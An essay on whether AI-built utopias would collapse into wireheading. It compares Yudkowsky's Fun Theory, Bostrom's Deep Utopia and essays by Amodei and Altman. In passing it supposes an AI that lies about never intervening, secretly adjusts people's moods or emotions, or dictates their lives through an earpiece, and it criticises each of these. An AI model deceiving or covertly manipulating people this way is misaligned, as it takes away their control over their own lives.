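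Under the first law of Fun Theory, authors should picture a typical day in the life of someone who has been adapting to utopia for a while. A heaven with streets of gold and no work sounds wonderful to a tired peasant, but it might be less fun after two months. Permanent pleasure fails this test if people adapt to it. An electrode could pass by preventing adaptation, so the case against it depends more on the laws about challenge and novelty. Yudkowsky points out that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. He would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges, whereas the engineers' machine would remove everything, including the challenges.

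He also wants people to keep having experiences that teach them something. Cleverer people generalize faster and so use up novelty sooner, but they can also take on problems that were beyond them before. He would therefore have people grow more intelligent over time, slowly enough to make sense of what has already happened to them. Another law requires each life to keep getting better, which would be impossible for someone who received the greatest possible pleasure at the start.

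An AI could satisfy these demands with an endless series of delightful video games, each harder than the last. Yudkowsky rules this out with a law against breaking life into disconnected episodes that have no lasting consequences. A commenter on the list objected that he was underrating games, because players can talk about a virtual world with friends and take what they learned into the next one. That seems right, but such games do have lasting consequences, and the law still excludes games that leave the player with nothing gained or lost.

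A good life in Fun Theory also involves other people. Yudkowsky thinks human minds are among the most complicated things people deal with, so a world in which people need each other less is simpler and poorer. He warns authors against handing out artificially perfect romantic partners, which he had just tried in his story *Failed Utopia #4-2*. A person with such a partner might have little reason to speak to anybody else, even though the partner wouldn't stimulate pleasure directly, as an electrode in the brain would.

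### Two ways in which help can harm

All of this could still be true of Ann's life if an AI arranged every detail of it, choosing her challenges, timing her surprises and making sure she met the right friends. Yudkowsky argues against such a life in his laws about living by one's own strength. He observes that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and played their own music, while the people in imagined futures press buttons they don't understand. He wants people to use their own bodies and brains, or tools they know how to build, and to become more formidable as they get older.

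*Free to Optimize* (2009) identifies two ways a much stronger helper can do harm. The helper may be so effective that a person's choices no longer affect how things turn out. Or the person may come to rely on being rescued and stop trying, as some children do when their parents give them a hundred-million-dollar trust fund.

Since the second harm comes from what people believe, an AI could try to prevent it by lying. It could promise never to step in, then step in whenever things went badly. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might manage this deception, but he rejects it, as he rejects the holodeck, because people want to steer their own lives and not just think they do.

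The first harm is harder to see, and he illustrates it with money. An AI that ensures a man has at least $1,000,000 predicts that he will earn $999,750 by his own efforts, so it gives him $250 and leaves him alone. He would have been equally rich if the AI had predicted that he would do nothing, because it would then have given him the whole million, even though he seems to have done 99.975% of the work. A second AI gives him $1,000,000 whatever it expects him to do.

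| What the man does | Total with the AI that tops him up | Total with the AI that gives a flat million |
|---|---|---|
| Works | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| Does nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Difference his work makes | $0 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives 4,000 times as much but interferes less, because every dollar the man earns still adds to his total. Yudkowsky admits that this has a strange consequence. If the second AI had given the same million in order to bring the man's total to exactly $1,999,750, his work would again have made no difference to that total, even though the gift and his life would have been the same. So whether help is harmful can depend on how the AI decided what to give. A commenter suggested a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less hard.

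The same table can be applied to happiness. Suppose an AI raises Ann's mood to nine out of ten every evening. On most days she gets to 8.9 by herself, and the AI adds the rest with a tiny adjustment to her brain that she never notices. On the day her daughter stops speaking to her, it adds much more. Ann has friends, work and challenges, but she would feel equally good without them, so the AI is in effect wireheading her. *Free to Optimize* probably comes closest of all the essays to explaining what is wrong with this.

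Yudkowsky's remedy is a set of simple, stable rules like the background rules he had considered for CEV. People could learn these rules and plan around them, just as they learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying to it. A commenter doubted that the improvements people want could be that simple. A rule against needless suffering, for example, might require something intelligent to apply it, and people would then be living under an alien mind after all. One reply was that the rules need to be predictable to people, but not necessarily short. A human judge's reasoning is complicated, but other humans can usually guess the verdict because they think in similar ways. They would find it much harder to guess what a superintelligence would do.

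### What is wrong with the Culture

Yudkowsky tests these ideas on the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, which he considers the utopia that others must improve on. The Culture's appeal has lasted, and Boucher and McAvan (2026) report in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all said they like reading Banks.

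People in the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, are healthy and beautiful, live for about four hundred years, and have glands in their brains that release euphoric drugs on command. Vastly superior AIs called Minds run their ships and cities. The citizens also travel, fall in love and play very complicated games, so they aren't wireheaded. But in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky finds that their games have few lasting consequences and that a citizen who wants something simply asks a Mind for it. They also don't seem to get any smarter, and he suspects this has something to do with why they choose to die.

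Yudkowsky objects mainly to the presence of the Minds, even if they never meddle. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch while the four children contribute little. The Culture's people take pride in helping less advanced civilizations, but a Mind could do that job better and faster. And a life justified only by rescuing others would lose its point once nobody needed rescuing. He would prefer a superintelligence that isn't conscious and stays out of the way, so existing people could remain the main characters and perhaps grow into Minds themselves.

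Some readers defended the Culture. One argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from people who want to seize power. Another pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, somebody will do it first and overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky could answer the first objection by letting an unobtrusive AI keep the peace. The second is harder to answer, because he would have to either hold the fastest people back or accept that the rest will share their world with a Mind.

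### Bliss that is always on offer

A more permissive AI might leave everybody's life alone and keep an electrode available for anyone who asks. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the offer could harm even people who always refuse it. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that lets the player bypass every enemy and still collect all the rewards on the way to the end of the level. Even a player determined not to use it would enjoy the game less, knowing at every step that there was an easier path.

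He also appeals to research on choice. People feel losses about two to two and a half times as strongly as gains, so someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may be less satisfied than someone who picks from two, having passed up thirteen. A commenter later linked to research that found no significant effect of larger menus on satisfaction, so this evidence is weaker than it looks in the essay. The corridor example doesn't depend on those studies, because the problem is the kind of option the corridor is, not the number of options.

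People will also sometimes give in. Yudkowsky's example is the Golden Oecumene, the future society in John C. Wright's novels, where anyone can get perfect virtual worlds and addictive drugs at any time. According to the summary of *Devil's Offers* that MinibearRex (2013) reposted on LessWrong, a single failure of resolve in a lifetime could mean permanent addiction or a bad edit to one's own brain. Even a very small daily chance of giving in would add up over a life of thousands of years. At one in a million per day, about 31% of people would have given in after a thousand years.

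Yudkowsky thinks people who have grown strong enough to harm themselves without help should perhaps be free to do so, and he hopes they will know better by then. He therefore doesn't conclude that the AI should forbid bliss, but he thinks that the more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to reach. The AI would refuse to make Ann an implant, but it might let her spend decades learning neuroscience and build one herself. This would stop someone acting on impulse but not a patient hedonist, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether Ann could then sell implants to her neighbours.

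### Changing people until the laws no longer apply

The easiest option for Muehlhauser and Helm's machine was to change what people want. Yudkowsky discusses such changes in *Changing Emotions* (2009), where his main example is a man who wants to know what it is like to be a woman. The wish is easy to state, but he thinks granting it fully would mean rearranging billions of neurons, and the new person might be unable to make sense of the man's memories. He warns that changing emotions is particularly dangerous because a bad change can remove the desire to undo it: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." Someone who lost the capacity for boredom, for example, would not miss it, because monotony would no longer bother them.

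Under one of Fun Theory's laws, authors should look for a change to the environment before they change anybody's mind, and then prefer small changes to big ones. But this is only an order of preference. Yudkowsky doesn't think people can keep their present emotions forever, and doubts that anyone wants to still be craving chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun goes cold. He ends the essay by asking what distinguishes a good emotional change from a bad one, but doesn't answer.

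The gap matters because of the law about superior beings. Yudkowsky gives two ways to stop people from feeling overshadowed by Minds. The AI can keep the Minds off people's playing field, or somebody can change people's emotions "so that they don't mind being unnecessary". He says that writers can't use the second solution in fiction for human readers, which suggests that it could be used in the real world.

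If an AI may remove people's wish to be needed, it is hard to see why it shouldn't remove other inconvenient wishes. If it couldn't find enough new challenges, it could make people less easily bored. If friendships kept causing pain, it could make people need them less. Each change might be small and leave people content with the result. But after enough changes, people would no longer care about the things the laws on challenge, novelty and other people are meant to protect, and they would be satisfied with pleasure from an electrode.

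Yudkowsky partly guards against this. Another of his laws is that people should not be the "sculpted material" of more powerful beings, which seems to forbid an AI from making such changes on its own initiative. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he applies the emotional solution mainly to minds that don't exist yet. But people could choose the changes for themselves, and a society that designed each new generation to be a little easier to please could reach the same result without altering anyone.

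He doesn't claim to have closed these gaps. At the end of the list he leaves it to the reader, "At least for now", to find a world that satisfies all the laws at once. An author doesn't need such a world, because a story only has to convince people while they are reading it.

### Would it be so bad to stop being bored?

Some critics start with boredom because much of Fun Theory depends on it. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they want new cars for status, not because they expect to learn something. Another commenter replied that those lives still vary far more than a repeated video-game level, and that most people would find real repetition unbearable. This seems likely, but it supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, because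 people might need variety without needing to learn anything. An AI could supply that variety without much depth.

Others think boredom is only a tool that moves people on when an activity has stopped serving their goals. On this view, a being that didn't love novelty would still explore for as long as exploring was useful. Exploring a galaxy would take a very long time, so the being's future need not be dull. But the search would eventually end, and Yudkowsky's example of the aliens shows that people might not have to take part. They could leave the exploring to unconscious machines and spend the whole time in bliss.

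In 2021 a LessWrong post called *Utopic Nightmares* proposed editing boredom out of human life once technology had stopped bringing much further improvement. *Against Against Boredom* answers with a small model. An agent tries to maximize V, the number of future states it could still reach, and V is zero if the agent is dead. It feels pleasure when V rises and pain when V falls, so its feeling R at any moment is

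R = (change in V) + c

where c is a constant that sets how it feels when nothing changes. With a positive c, an agent that is stuck in one place feels endless bliss. With a negative c it suffers, and that suffering is boredom. Evolution apparently gave people a negative c, which is useful because it drives them away from a position that is merely better than its immediate surroundings. Raising c would make a stuck agent feel better without giving it a single new option.

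The model gives a good reason to keep boredom while there is still something to find. It is less successful against the hedonist, because it assumes that wellbeing is V. Somebody who thinks wellbeing is R will regard a higher c as a real improvement. The original proposer also replied that people could wait to make the change until they understood all its effects and had so little left to gain that further growth wasn't worth the pleasure they were giving up. Another participant answered that people can only find out whether there is something better elsewhere by looking. But after a long enough search that answer becomes less convincing too, and Yudkowsky had accepted that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably stop itself from getting bored with its own basic thought processes. A character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* goes much further and makes himself endlessly fascinated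 by woodwork.

### One man's tastes

In *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), the LessWrong contributor Alicorn finds that many of the laws describe a place she wouldn't like. She hates the idea that the future should keep surprising her. She likes using tools other people have made, and doesn't want to "eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah" while she works out how to fire pottery. If living by her own strength meant whittling her own flute, she would sing instead.

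Alicorn doesn't object to other people living this way, only to an AI that makes everybody do it. If people in such a world couldn't have something, they would know that somebody had once believed in some Laws of Fun and programmed them in. She compares this to being given busywork at school. The programmer's role is a problem for Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity. Nobody resents gravity, because nobody chose it, but a person refused an implant or a finished flute would know whom to blame.

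The commenter Will Sawin suggested giving flute players a flute at the start and letting them earn their other rewards by playing it. He wrote that the rules could suit each person even if people didn't choose them. This would help Alicorn, but it gives up the part of Yudkowsky's remedy that made the rules the same for everyone. An AI that designs separate rules for each person is close to arranging each person's life.

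Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, gave the more basic reply that the laws are meant to teach readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, not to give an AI rules to enforce. One lesson of the series, he argued, is that any simple set of rules will have faults of this kind, so programmers should give an AI a way to work out what the rules should be. This answers the charge that Yudkowsky wants to force his tastes on everyone, and it fits his refusal to write his own values into CEV.

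But it also means the laws don't stop an AI from wireheading anybody. They would influence the AI only to the extent that people still wanted what Yudkowsky describes after learning and thinking more. In the same discussion, a reader called Mass_Driver wrote that he would sign up for an experience machine "without much hesitation" if it really worked as advertised, and that his main reaction to the drugged and entertained upper castes of *Brave New World* had been that he couldn't wait.

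## Bostrom's five defences of a worthwhile life in a solved world

Bostrom has more sympathy for people like Mass_Driver. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he counts pleasure as the first good a utopia has to offer, then adds four others that people could have along with it. He calls the set five rings of defence against futility. He assumes that a superintelligence already does what people want and asks what they would then have to live for, rather than proposing a design for an AI.

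The book takes the form of a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, interspersed with fables. A dean cuts off the last lecture before Bostrom gets to the meaning of life. His conclusions can therefore be hard to identify, though he has stated several of them more directly in interviews.

### How effort loses its point

Bostrom reaches a solved world in stages. In the first, which he calls shallow redundancy, machines learn to do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. A few jobs may survive because customers want a human being, and his examples in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, are priests, prostitutes and politicians. He thinks people could live well at this stage if their culture taught them to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation. As Peter McCluskey notes in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Bostrom points out that children and retired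 people already live without jobs, and nobody regards that as a failure.

At the next stage, deep redundancy, leisure loses its practical point too. Philosopher Matthew Hammerton's review gives two of Bostrom's examples: people wouldn't need to exercise to get fit if tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, or study to learn things if an AI could edit the knowledge into their brains (Hammerton 2024, *Deep Utopia*). Bostrom told Bi that editing knowledge into a brain would take a mature superintelligence, because it would have to read up to trillions of connections, work out what they encode, plan changes that leave the rest of the person intact, and make them.

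Parenting remains worthwhile a little longer. But if an AI could bring up a child better than any human, parents would be "slightly harming" the child whenever they did the job themselves, Bostrom writes in a passage quoted in Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*.

Bostrom calls this condition post-instrumental. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. Needs such as paying the rent and brushing their teeth have always shaped people's lives. He wonders whether people would just become "contented pleasure blobs" without them.

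Some desires go unmet even in a solved world. If two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world, one has to be disappointed. But neither could get a bigger yacht by working harder, because machines in that world do every practical task better than people.

The last stage is a plastic utopia, a solved world in which people can also reshape their own minds and feelings. Anyone who felt useless could turn the feeling off, but people would also lose another reason to do things. A person who wants the satisfaction of climbing a mountain currently has to climb one, but in a plastic utopia they could have the same satisfaction in bed. The electrode is then one of many safe options, and Bostrom needs to explain what the others have that it lacks.

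### Pleasure, and something to take pleasure in

The first defence is hedonic valence, or how good an experience feels, and it applies fully to a wireheaded person's life. Bostrom thinks the end of disease and pain might be reason enough to want utopia, but he sets that aside and starts his list of positive goods with pleasure. He told Clearer Thinking that pleasure is a trite subject but "might ultimately be the most important single thing".

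Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes bliss as a limit on how badly utopia can go, because people who can't find anything else worth doing can at least be perfectly happy forever. He also repeats Bostrom's warning not to judge this prospect by drugs and pornography, which are poor imitations of it. Yudkowsky considers the same outcome a tragedy to avoid.

Bostrom suspects that people who look down on pure pleasure would change their minds if they could sample what a mature technology would offer. They might, but this would be weaker evidence of the pleasure's value than it seems, because the sample could either show them how good the pleasure is or just make them want more, as electrical brain stimulation did to Olds's rats.

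The second defence, experience texture, gives the pleasure an object. People can enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness. Bostrom notes that some traditional ideas of heaven work this way, with souls feeling love and happiness because they contemplate God. In a plastic utopia, people could also increase their ability to appreciate such things. Alexander imagines readers with the judgement of the critic Harold Bloom, and even more capable beings who enjoy art as far beyond present-day people as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

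A wireheaded person's experience lacks texture. But an AI could supply some of it in the same way as the pleasure, for instance by stimulating the brain to produce a vision of a cathedral along with the awe. So the second defence doesn't rule out life in Nozick's experience machine. Understanding is harder to fake than awe, because a person can feel sure they have grasped a proof when they haven't.

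Improving appreciation too much is also a risk. Bostrom writes, in a line Chace quotes in his review, that with enough aesthetic sense "a duck's beak can fascinate for weeks". Perhaps a brick could too, and then it becomes hard to distinguish someone with this much aesthetic sense from the victims of Muehlhauser and Helm's machine, which added full pleasure to every sensation. One test would be to swap the beak for a bad plastic copy. Someone who really appreciated the beak would notice the change and enjoy the copy less.

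### Things to do and things to aim for

The third defence, autotelic activity, means doing something for its own sake. It adds activity to pleasure and texture, which a person could have while lying still. Alexander illustrates it with a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with a Jane Austen novel by the fire. Nobody would accuse this man of wireheading. His routine would also survive in a solved world, because he walks the dog for the sake of the walk and would miss out on it if a robot went instead.

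An implant needn't paralyse anyone, so a wireheaded man could in principle walk his dog too. But he would feel exactly as good if he stayed at home, or if the dog died, so enjoyment would no longer give him a reason to go.

Bostrom's fourth defence is artificial purpose, in which people adopt a goal in order to have something to strive for, which a walk doesn't give them. His example is golf, in which players try to get a ball into eighteen holes with a club. They could carry the ball to each hole by hand, but the goal they have set themselves limits how they may get it there. In utopia, it would also have to rule out asking the AI to do it. Climbers already accept a similar rule on Everest, since those who can afford a helicopter don't think taking one to the summit would count.

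A machine could give a wireheaded person a goal and help them reach it, but success would feel no better than failure. Striving seems to require feelings that depend at least partly on the outcome, and permanent maximum pleasure rules that out. Artificial purpose therefore conflicts with wireheading more directly than the first three defences do. It would still not meet the standards of Fun Theory unless the games had lasting consequences.

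Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He imagines a weightlifter whose genes and training scientists understand so completely that a computer can predict without error how much she will lift in two years. The gifted athlete who missed the fewest training sessions would win. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor would buy the best one. Team games would be harder to predict, but a computer might still correctly calculate that one side had a 78.6% chance of winning.

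This is a serious problem for sports that measure a body's limits, but less so for games in which the fun is deciding what to do next. Players of those games might agree not to look at the forecast. Similarly, Bostrom suggests to Bi that people might save some of their ignorance for a special occasion, like a rare bottle of champagne, because it could become scarce in a very long life.

### What only one particular person can do

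Some people will find invented goals fake, however good the game is, because nobody needs a golf ball to go into a hole. Sociocultural entanglement, the fifth defence, gives them goals that come from other people. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suggests the example of a wedding speech. Suppose Ann's daughter wants a speech written by her mother. An AI could write a better one, but it wouldn't be what the daughter wanted. As long as Ann cares about her daughter's wishes, she has to write the speech herself.

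Bostrom thinks many reasons of this type would survive. A tradition hasn't continued if robots perform the rituals while people stay at home. A handmade gift expresses something that a better machine-made one would not. He gives Bi the example of a robot that replaces a parent so perfectly that nobody notices. The child might get better care, but the relationship with the actual parent would be over, and anyone who cares about truth in relationships could count that as a loss.

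This defence does the most to exclude wireheading. Ann can't write the speech while an implant absorbs her, and if an AI moved her hand across the page, the AI would still be the one writing it. The fifth defence goes further than the fourth because somebody else loses out if she gives up, whereas a golfer can drop golf without letting anyone down.

Alexander finds some of these purposes "a little gimmicky". In his version of the simplest case, one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, purely to give the climber a reason. Bostrom admits on the podcast that this is "a bit hokey", but says that subtler cases are common. His answer works for Ann, whose daughter wants the speech for her own reasons, but not for people who take up wishes just to keep each other busy, and there might be a lot of them in a solved world.

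Religious practice is one of Bostrom's best examples, since a robot can't fast or go to church on anyone's behalf. Alexander replies that a vastly more intelligent humanity might find out which religion is true. If none is, the reason for the ritual disappears, and if one is, going to church becomes like doing one's taxes. But this objection affects only practices that depend on a doctrine. Descendants can still honour a grandmother's wish to be remembered, whatever they discover about God.

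Plasticity is a bigger threat, because Ann's daughter could have her mind adjusted so that a machine's speech pleased her just as much, and Ann would then have nothing to do. Nobody would have forced this on either of them. People might also drift apart without altering their minds, because Bostrom expects AI companions to become more charming than most human friends. He notes that this repels people, including himself to some extent, and asks whether the reaction is only a prejudice of his generation.

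Bostrom hopes that people will notice other reasons once the urgent ones have gone. He calls these quiet values and compares them to the stars, which the sun hides during the day. Hunger and injustice now rightly take up people's attention, but in a solved world people could care more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. The comparison also suggests a danger in the first defence, because constant bliss might hide the quiet values just as hunger does.

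### Which values would run short

Bostrom also considers interest, fulfilment, richness, purpose and meaning as separate values, so a life can have plenty of one and little of another. Roughly, fulfilment means developing and using one's abilities, and richness means having varied and complex experiences. A person in contentless bliss would have neither, but both seem easy to find in a solved world, since people could enlarge their abilities and an AI could devise tasks that used them fully.

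Interest is harder to keep up. People in a plastic utopia could abolish boredom, but Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Chace reports that Bostrom's example is the woodworker from *Permutation City*. The man isn't bored after making hundreds of thousands of chair legs, but Bostrom still thinks his life is boring.

The supply of profound truths that a human mind can grasp may be limited, and Bostrom isn't sure whether great art would run out too. People could respond by drawing finer distinctions, so that smaller differences became interesting. He compares a life that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules but keeps making new patterns. He also argues that people already cope with life becoming less interesting. A toy xylophone interests a one-year-old more than any lecture will interest her as an adult, but adults who miss their childhood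 may really be missing the play and the people who looked after them.

Bostrom disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who thinks a future without novelty could lose most of its worth. Bostrom observes that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. If he is right, people can still enjoy things that interest them less than they once did, and a repetitive life could still be a good one. After reading these pages, McCluskey was unsure which kind of interestingness he valued.

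Purpose would be the scarcest of the five in a solved world, and natural purpose would come mostly from other people. Whether life there could be meaningful depends on which theory of meaning is true. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces something of value. Hammerton explains that people in a solved world would fail this test if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough for them to love and appreciate the good around them, which they would have better opportunities to do than people have now.

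Bostrom then sets out his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Chace, who credits it to Metz, explains that the purpose must take up much of a person's time and energy and reach beyond their everyday life. Hammerton thinks the theory is plausible and leaves room for meaning in utopia, but says Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals.

### Meaning on demand

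Alexander points out that people often describe a drug trip or a mystical vision as the most meaningful experience of their lives, so a technology that can induce pleasure could also induce a sense of meaning. He concludes that nobody in utopia need feel empty. He still sees a worry that people would feel happy and full of purpose when they had no right to. He calls this cheating, and reads Bostrom's defences as a series of answers for people with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating.

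If meaning is only a feeling, a wireheaded person can have as much of it as anyone else, and it gives them no reason to act. Metz avoids this result because, on his theory, a life can lack meaning however meaningful it feels. Bostrom's suggestion about loving the good is more vulnerable to this objection, since love and appreciation are states of mind that an AI could also induce. But the AI could not make something good just by making a person love it. The suggestion can therefore still exclude an induced love of nothing in particular, if it requires people to understand what they love.

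### Adding to pleasure without forbidding it

Yudkowsky's laws describe a life that an electrode would spoil. Bostrom has no such rule, but he tries to make a life of bliss alone less tempting by listing four other goods alongside it. If Ann chose the implant, he could tell her that she was missing some or all of those four, but his list doesn't imply that anyone should stop her.

Whether she would be making a mistake depends on how much those goods are worth. Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom suggests the pleasures of utopia might make up for a shortage of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. The same gap affects the choice between the implant and a fuller life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the implant gives Ann 100 points of pleasure, while a life with all five defences gives her 90 points of pleasure and 4 units of other goods. The fuller life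 is better, by 102 to 100, if each unit is worth 3 points, but worse, by 98 to 100, if each is worth 2.

Bostrom might reply that a person needn't give up any pleasure, because a plastic utopia would let them play games and contemplate beauty while feeling wonderful. This would reduce the conflict, but striving requires feelings that vary with success, so people who strive will sometimes feel less good than they could. And an AI that cared only about pleasure, the first defence, would still have a reason to remove the other four, as it would do by making hedonium.

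Hammerton guesses that Bostrom would say he never meant to write a technical work on value. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking something similar, saying that the book has no thesis and that he wrote it partly for whoever decides what the future should be like, perhaps people in an AI laboratory or a government. He wants them to approach that decision in an open-minded and generous mood, rather than project a passing thought onto the whole future. That is a reasonable aim for a book, but it would leave protection against universal bliss to those people's judgement.

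### Whose idea of a good life is it?

Robin Hanson doubts that Bostrom's answers would mean much to the people who eventually live in such a world. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that Bostrom asks his question on behalf of people like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Bostrom has little to say about honour, victory over one's enemies or having countless descendants, which mattered enormously to people in the past. Hanson expects the values of the distant future to be at least as unfamiliar as these. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis finds it odd that Bostrom considers only humans, when most inhabitants of a plastic utopia would probably not be human.

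Hanson is surely right that values will change, and a fixed list of five goods could look parochial in a thousand years. But the list is quite flexible. People who cared about honour could find it through the fifth defence, since honour depends on what others think of a person's deeds. Real conquest would be harder to accommodate, because it requires victims. Future beings may not share Bostrom's values, but that doesn't show they would prefer contentless pleasure.

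Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and McCluskey thinks this is a stronger argument than the ones Bostrom develops. If people can learn to live well without needing a purpose, a solved world is much less frightening. But the fourth and fifth defences, which conflict most with wireheading, also become less important. A person who had given up striving might be content with beauty and a clear mind. That life would still be far from wireheading, but closer to it than a life with pursuits like golf.

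Agatonović (2025) objects that human meaning and values are inseparable from work, and that Bostrom overlooks this. Bostrom's examples of children and pensioners count against the simplest form of this claim, since their lives aren't meaningless even though they don't work. Still, most children expect to become useful and most pensioners once were, and nobody has yet seen a society in which people were never needed at any age.

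### Places without a utopia

Alexander's favourite part of the book is Bostrom's suggestion, made almost in passing, that people could set up zones where the utopia is suspended, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. Purpose there wouldn't be artificial in the way that golf is, since the climber would need to find shelter and nobody else would provide it. But an injured climber might call out that she has changed her mind. If the machines would rescue her, the danger was never quite real, and if they wouldn't, a benevolent AI would be letting someone die who was begging for help. Alexander thinks it's a tough question whether zones with no way to opt out should be legal.

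Bostrom also imagines softer versions, such as farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails, or a century as Napoleon with no memory of any other life. The farmer would have real crops and neighbours, whereas the life as Napoleon, with its wars, ambition and strong sense of purpose, would take place inside an experience machine.

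## What AI developers say about pleasure, dependence and purpose

Bostrom wrote *Deep Utopia* partly for people in AI laboratories. The heads of several AI companies have published accounts of a good future, mostly as essays for the general public. Unlike CEV, none of these is a design for a superintelligence. When these executives worry about pleasure at all, they tend to picture people addicted to software. This is a milder form of the same problem, and it could arrive much sooner.

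### More moments of bliss

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects AI to do about a century's worth of neuroscience in that time. It would probably cure most mental illness, and would also help people who are merely anxious, drowsy or quick to anger. He also hopes to improve the baseline of human experience. Many people have had extraordinary moments of creative inspiration, love or meditative peace, and he thinks such moments could fill a larger part of their lives.

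Some of these improvements would come from new drugs and others from acting directly on the brain, perhaps with light or magnetic fields. Researchers can already make a neuron fire by shining a light on it, a technique called optogenetics. A more advanced version could presumably do to people what James Olds's electrodes did to rats. The future Amodei hopes for would therefore include the means to wirehead everyone, and a lot would depend on how people used them.

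Most of the moments he lists are about something, so they have what Bostrom calls experience texture, but he notes that drugs can trigger some of them. He doesn't limit how much of a life such moments should fill or discuss what would be missing if they filled all of it.

The main protection in Amodei's account is autonomy, which he counts among the basic human intuitions that are hard to argue with, along with fairness, cooperation and curiosity. Like the consent rule in *Creating Friendly AI*, respect for autonomy would protect Ann from an implant she didn't want but not from one she asked for.

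### Hobbies and fake jobs

Amodei doesn't expect life to lose its meaning once AI can do everything better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this rarely bothers them. He might spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, and he doesn't much mind that someone else is far faster. He expects people to take on difficult projects that last for years, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

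This is a good answer to the worry about being outdone. It is less useful in Bostrom's plastic utopia, where a device could give the same enjoyment to someone who stayed on the sofa. Amodei doesn't discuss this case, although the advances he hopes for in neuroscience would make such a device more likely.

He finds it harder to see how people would make a living. One suggestion, which he mentions only briefly, is an economy of AI systems that decide what to reward people for, based ultimately on human values, and give them resources for doing it. He says all such schemes have plenty of possible problems. If the systems rewarded study or friendship, people would have a reason to do more than lie still. But the systems would have great power over ordinary life, and some people would resent the tasks as Alicorn resented busywork.

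Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, is more relaxed about purpose. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs and are only playing games to entertain themselves. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look very fake to us, and has no doubt they will feel important and satisfying to the people doing them. But that feeling is weak evidence of a good life, because an AI could make any job feel important by adjusting the worker's brain.

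Sam Altman's better argument is that people are hard-wired to care about what other people think and do, and don't care very much about machines. If he is right, people will want to keep making things for each other, however well a machine could do it. But some people already have romantic relationships with AIs, so the preference for other people may be weaker than he hopes.

### A good life with an AI in charge

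In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay mostly about what could go wrong with AI, Amodei treats those relationships as an early hint that AI could change human life in an unhealthy way. He asks whether most people could end up "addicted" to interacting with AI. He also imagines an AI that watches people's every move and tells them exactly what to do and say, giving them a supposedly good life without "freedom or any pride of accomplishment".

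Suppose Ann wears an earpiece through which an AI tells her what to say to her daughter. They stop quarrelling, and both are happier. The AI hasn't altered anyone's brain, and Ann has a real relationship with a real person. But her judgement no longer affects how the relationship goes, which is close to the harm Yudkowsky described in *Free to Optimize*.

Amodei thinks this could happen through normal business incentives and "nominally consensual transactions". Consent is not enough, since Ann agrees to every piece of advice. He wants AI models to have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way thoughtful people would endorse and without subtle distortions.

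That standard works well when Ann and the thoughtful people agree. If she uses the earpiece for a month to get through a difficult time, nearly everyone would probably approve. But she may want it for the rest of her life because she is tired of quarrels, while thoughtful people think she would be better off without it. The AI would then have to either override her or leave her dependent, and Amodei doesn't explain whose opinion it should follow.

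Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but this part of it contains few remedies. Amodei proposes several measures against economic disruption, including progressive taxation. To guard against addiction and lives directed by AI, he proposes improving the document that sets out Claude's values, and hopes that trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent such problems. He considers purpose "a matter of attitude", since he thinks people need to stop tying their self-worth to the economic value they produce.

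Tax Research UK complains that he writes well about the speed of AI and the concentration of power but neglects what kind of society people are building with AI, when many are already lonely. The complaint is too strong, because he does raise that question, but he gives it only a few paragraphs.

### Social media as a warning

Altman comes closest to a rule against pleasing people in ways that override their long-term preferences when he says aligned AI should act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed. Its algorithms track people's short-term preferences well enough to keep them scrolling, but they do this by exploiting something in the brain that overrides long-term preferences. An electrode in the brain could do the same much more effectively, so his standard counts against using one on anyone who would rather have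 a fuller life in the long term.

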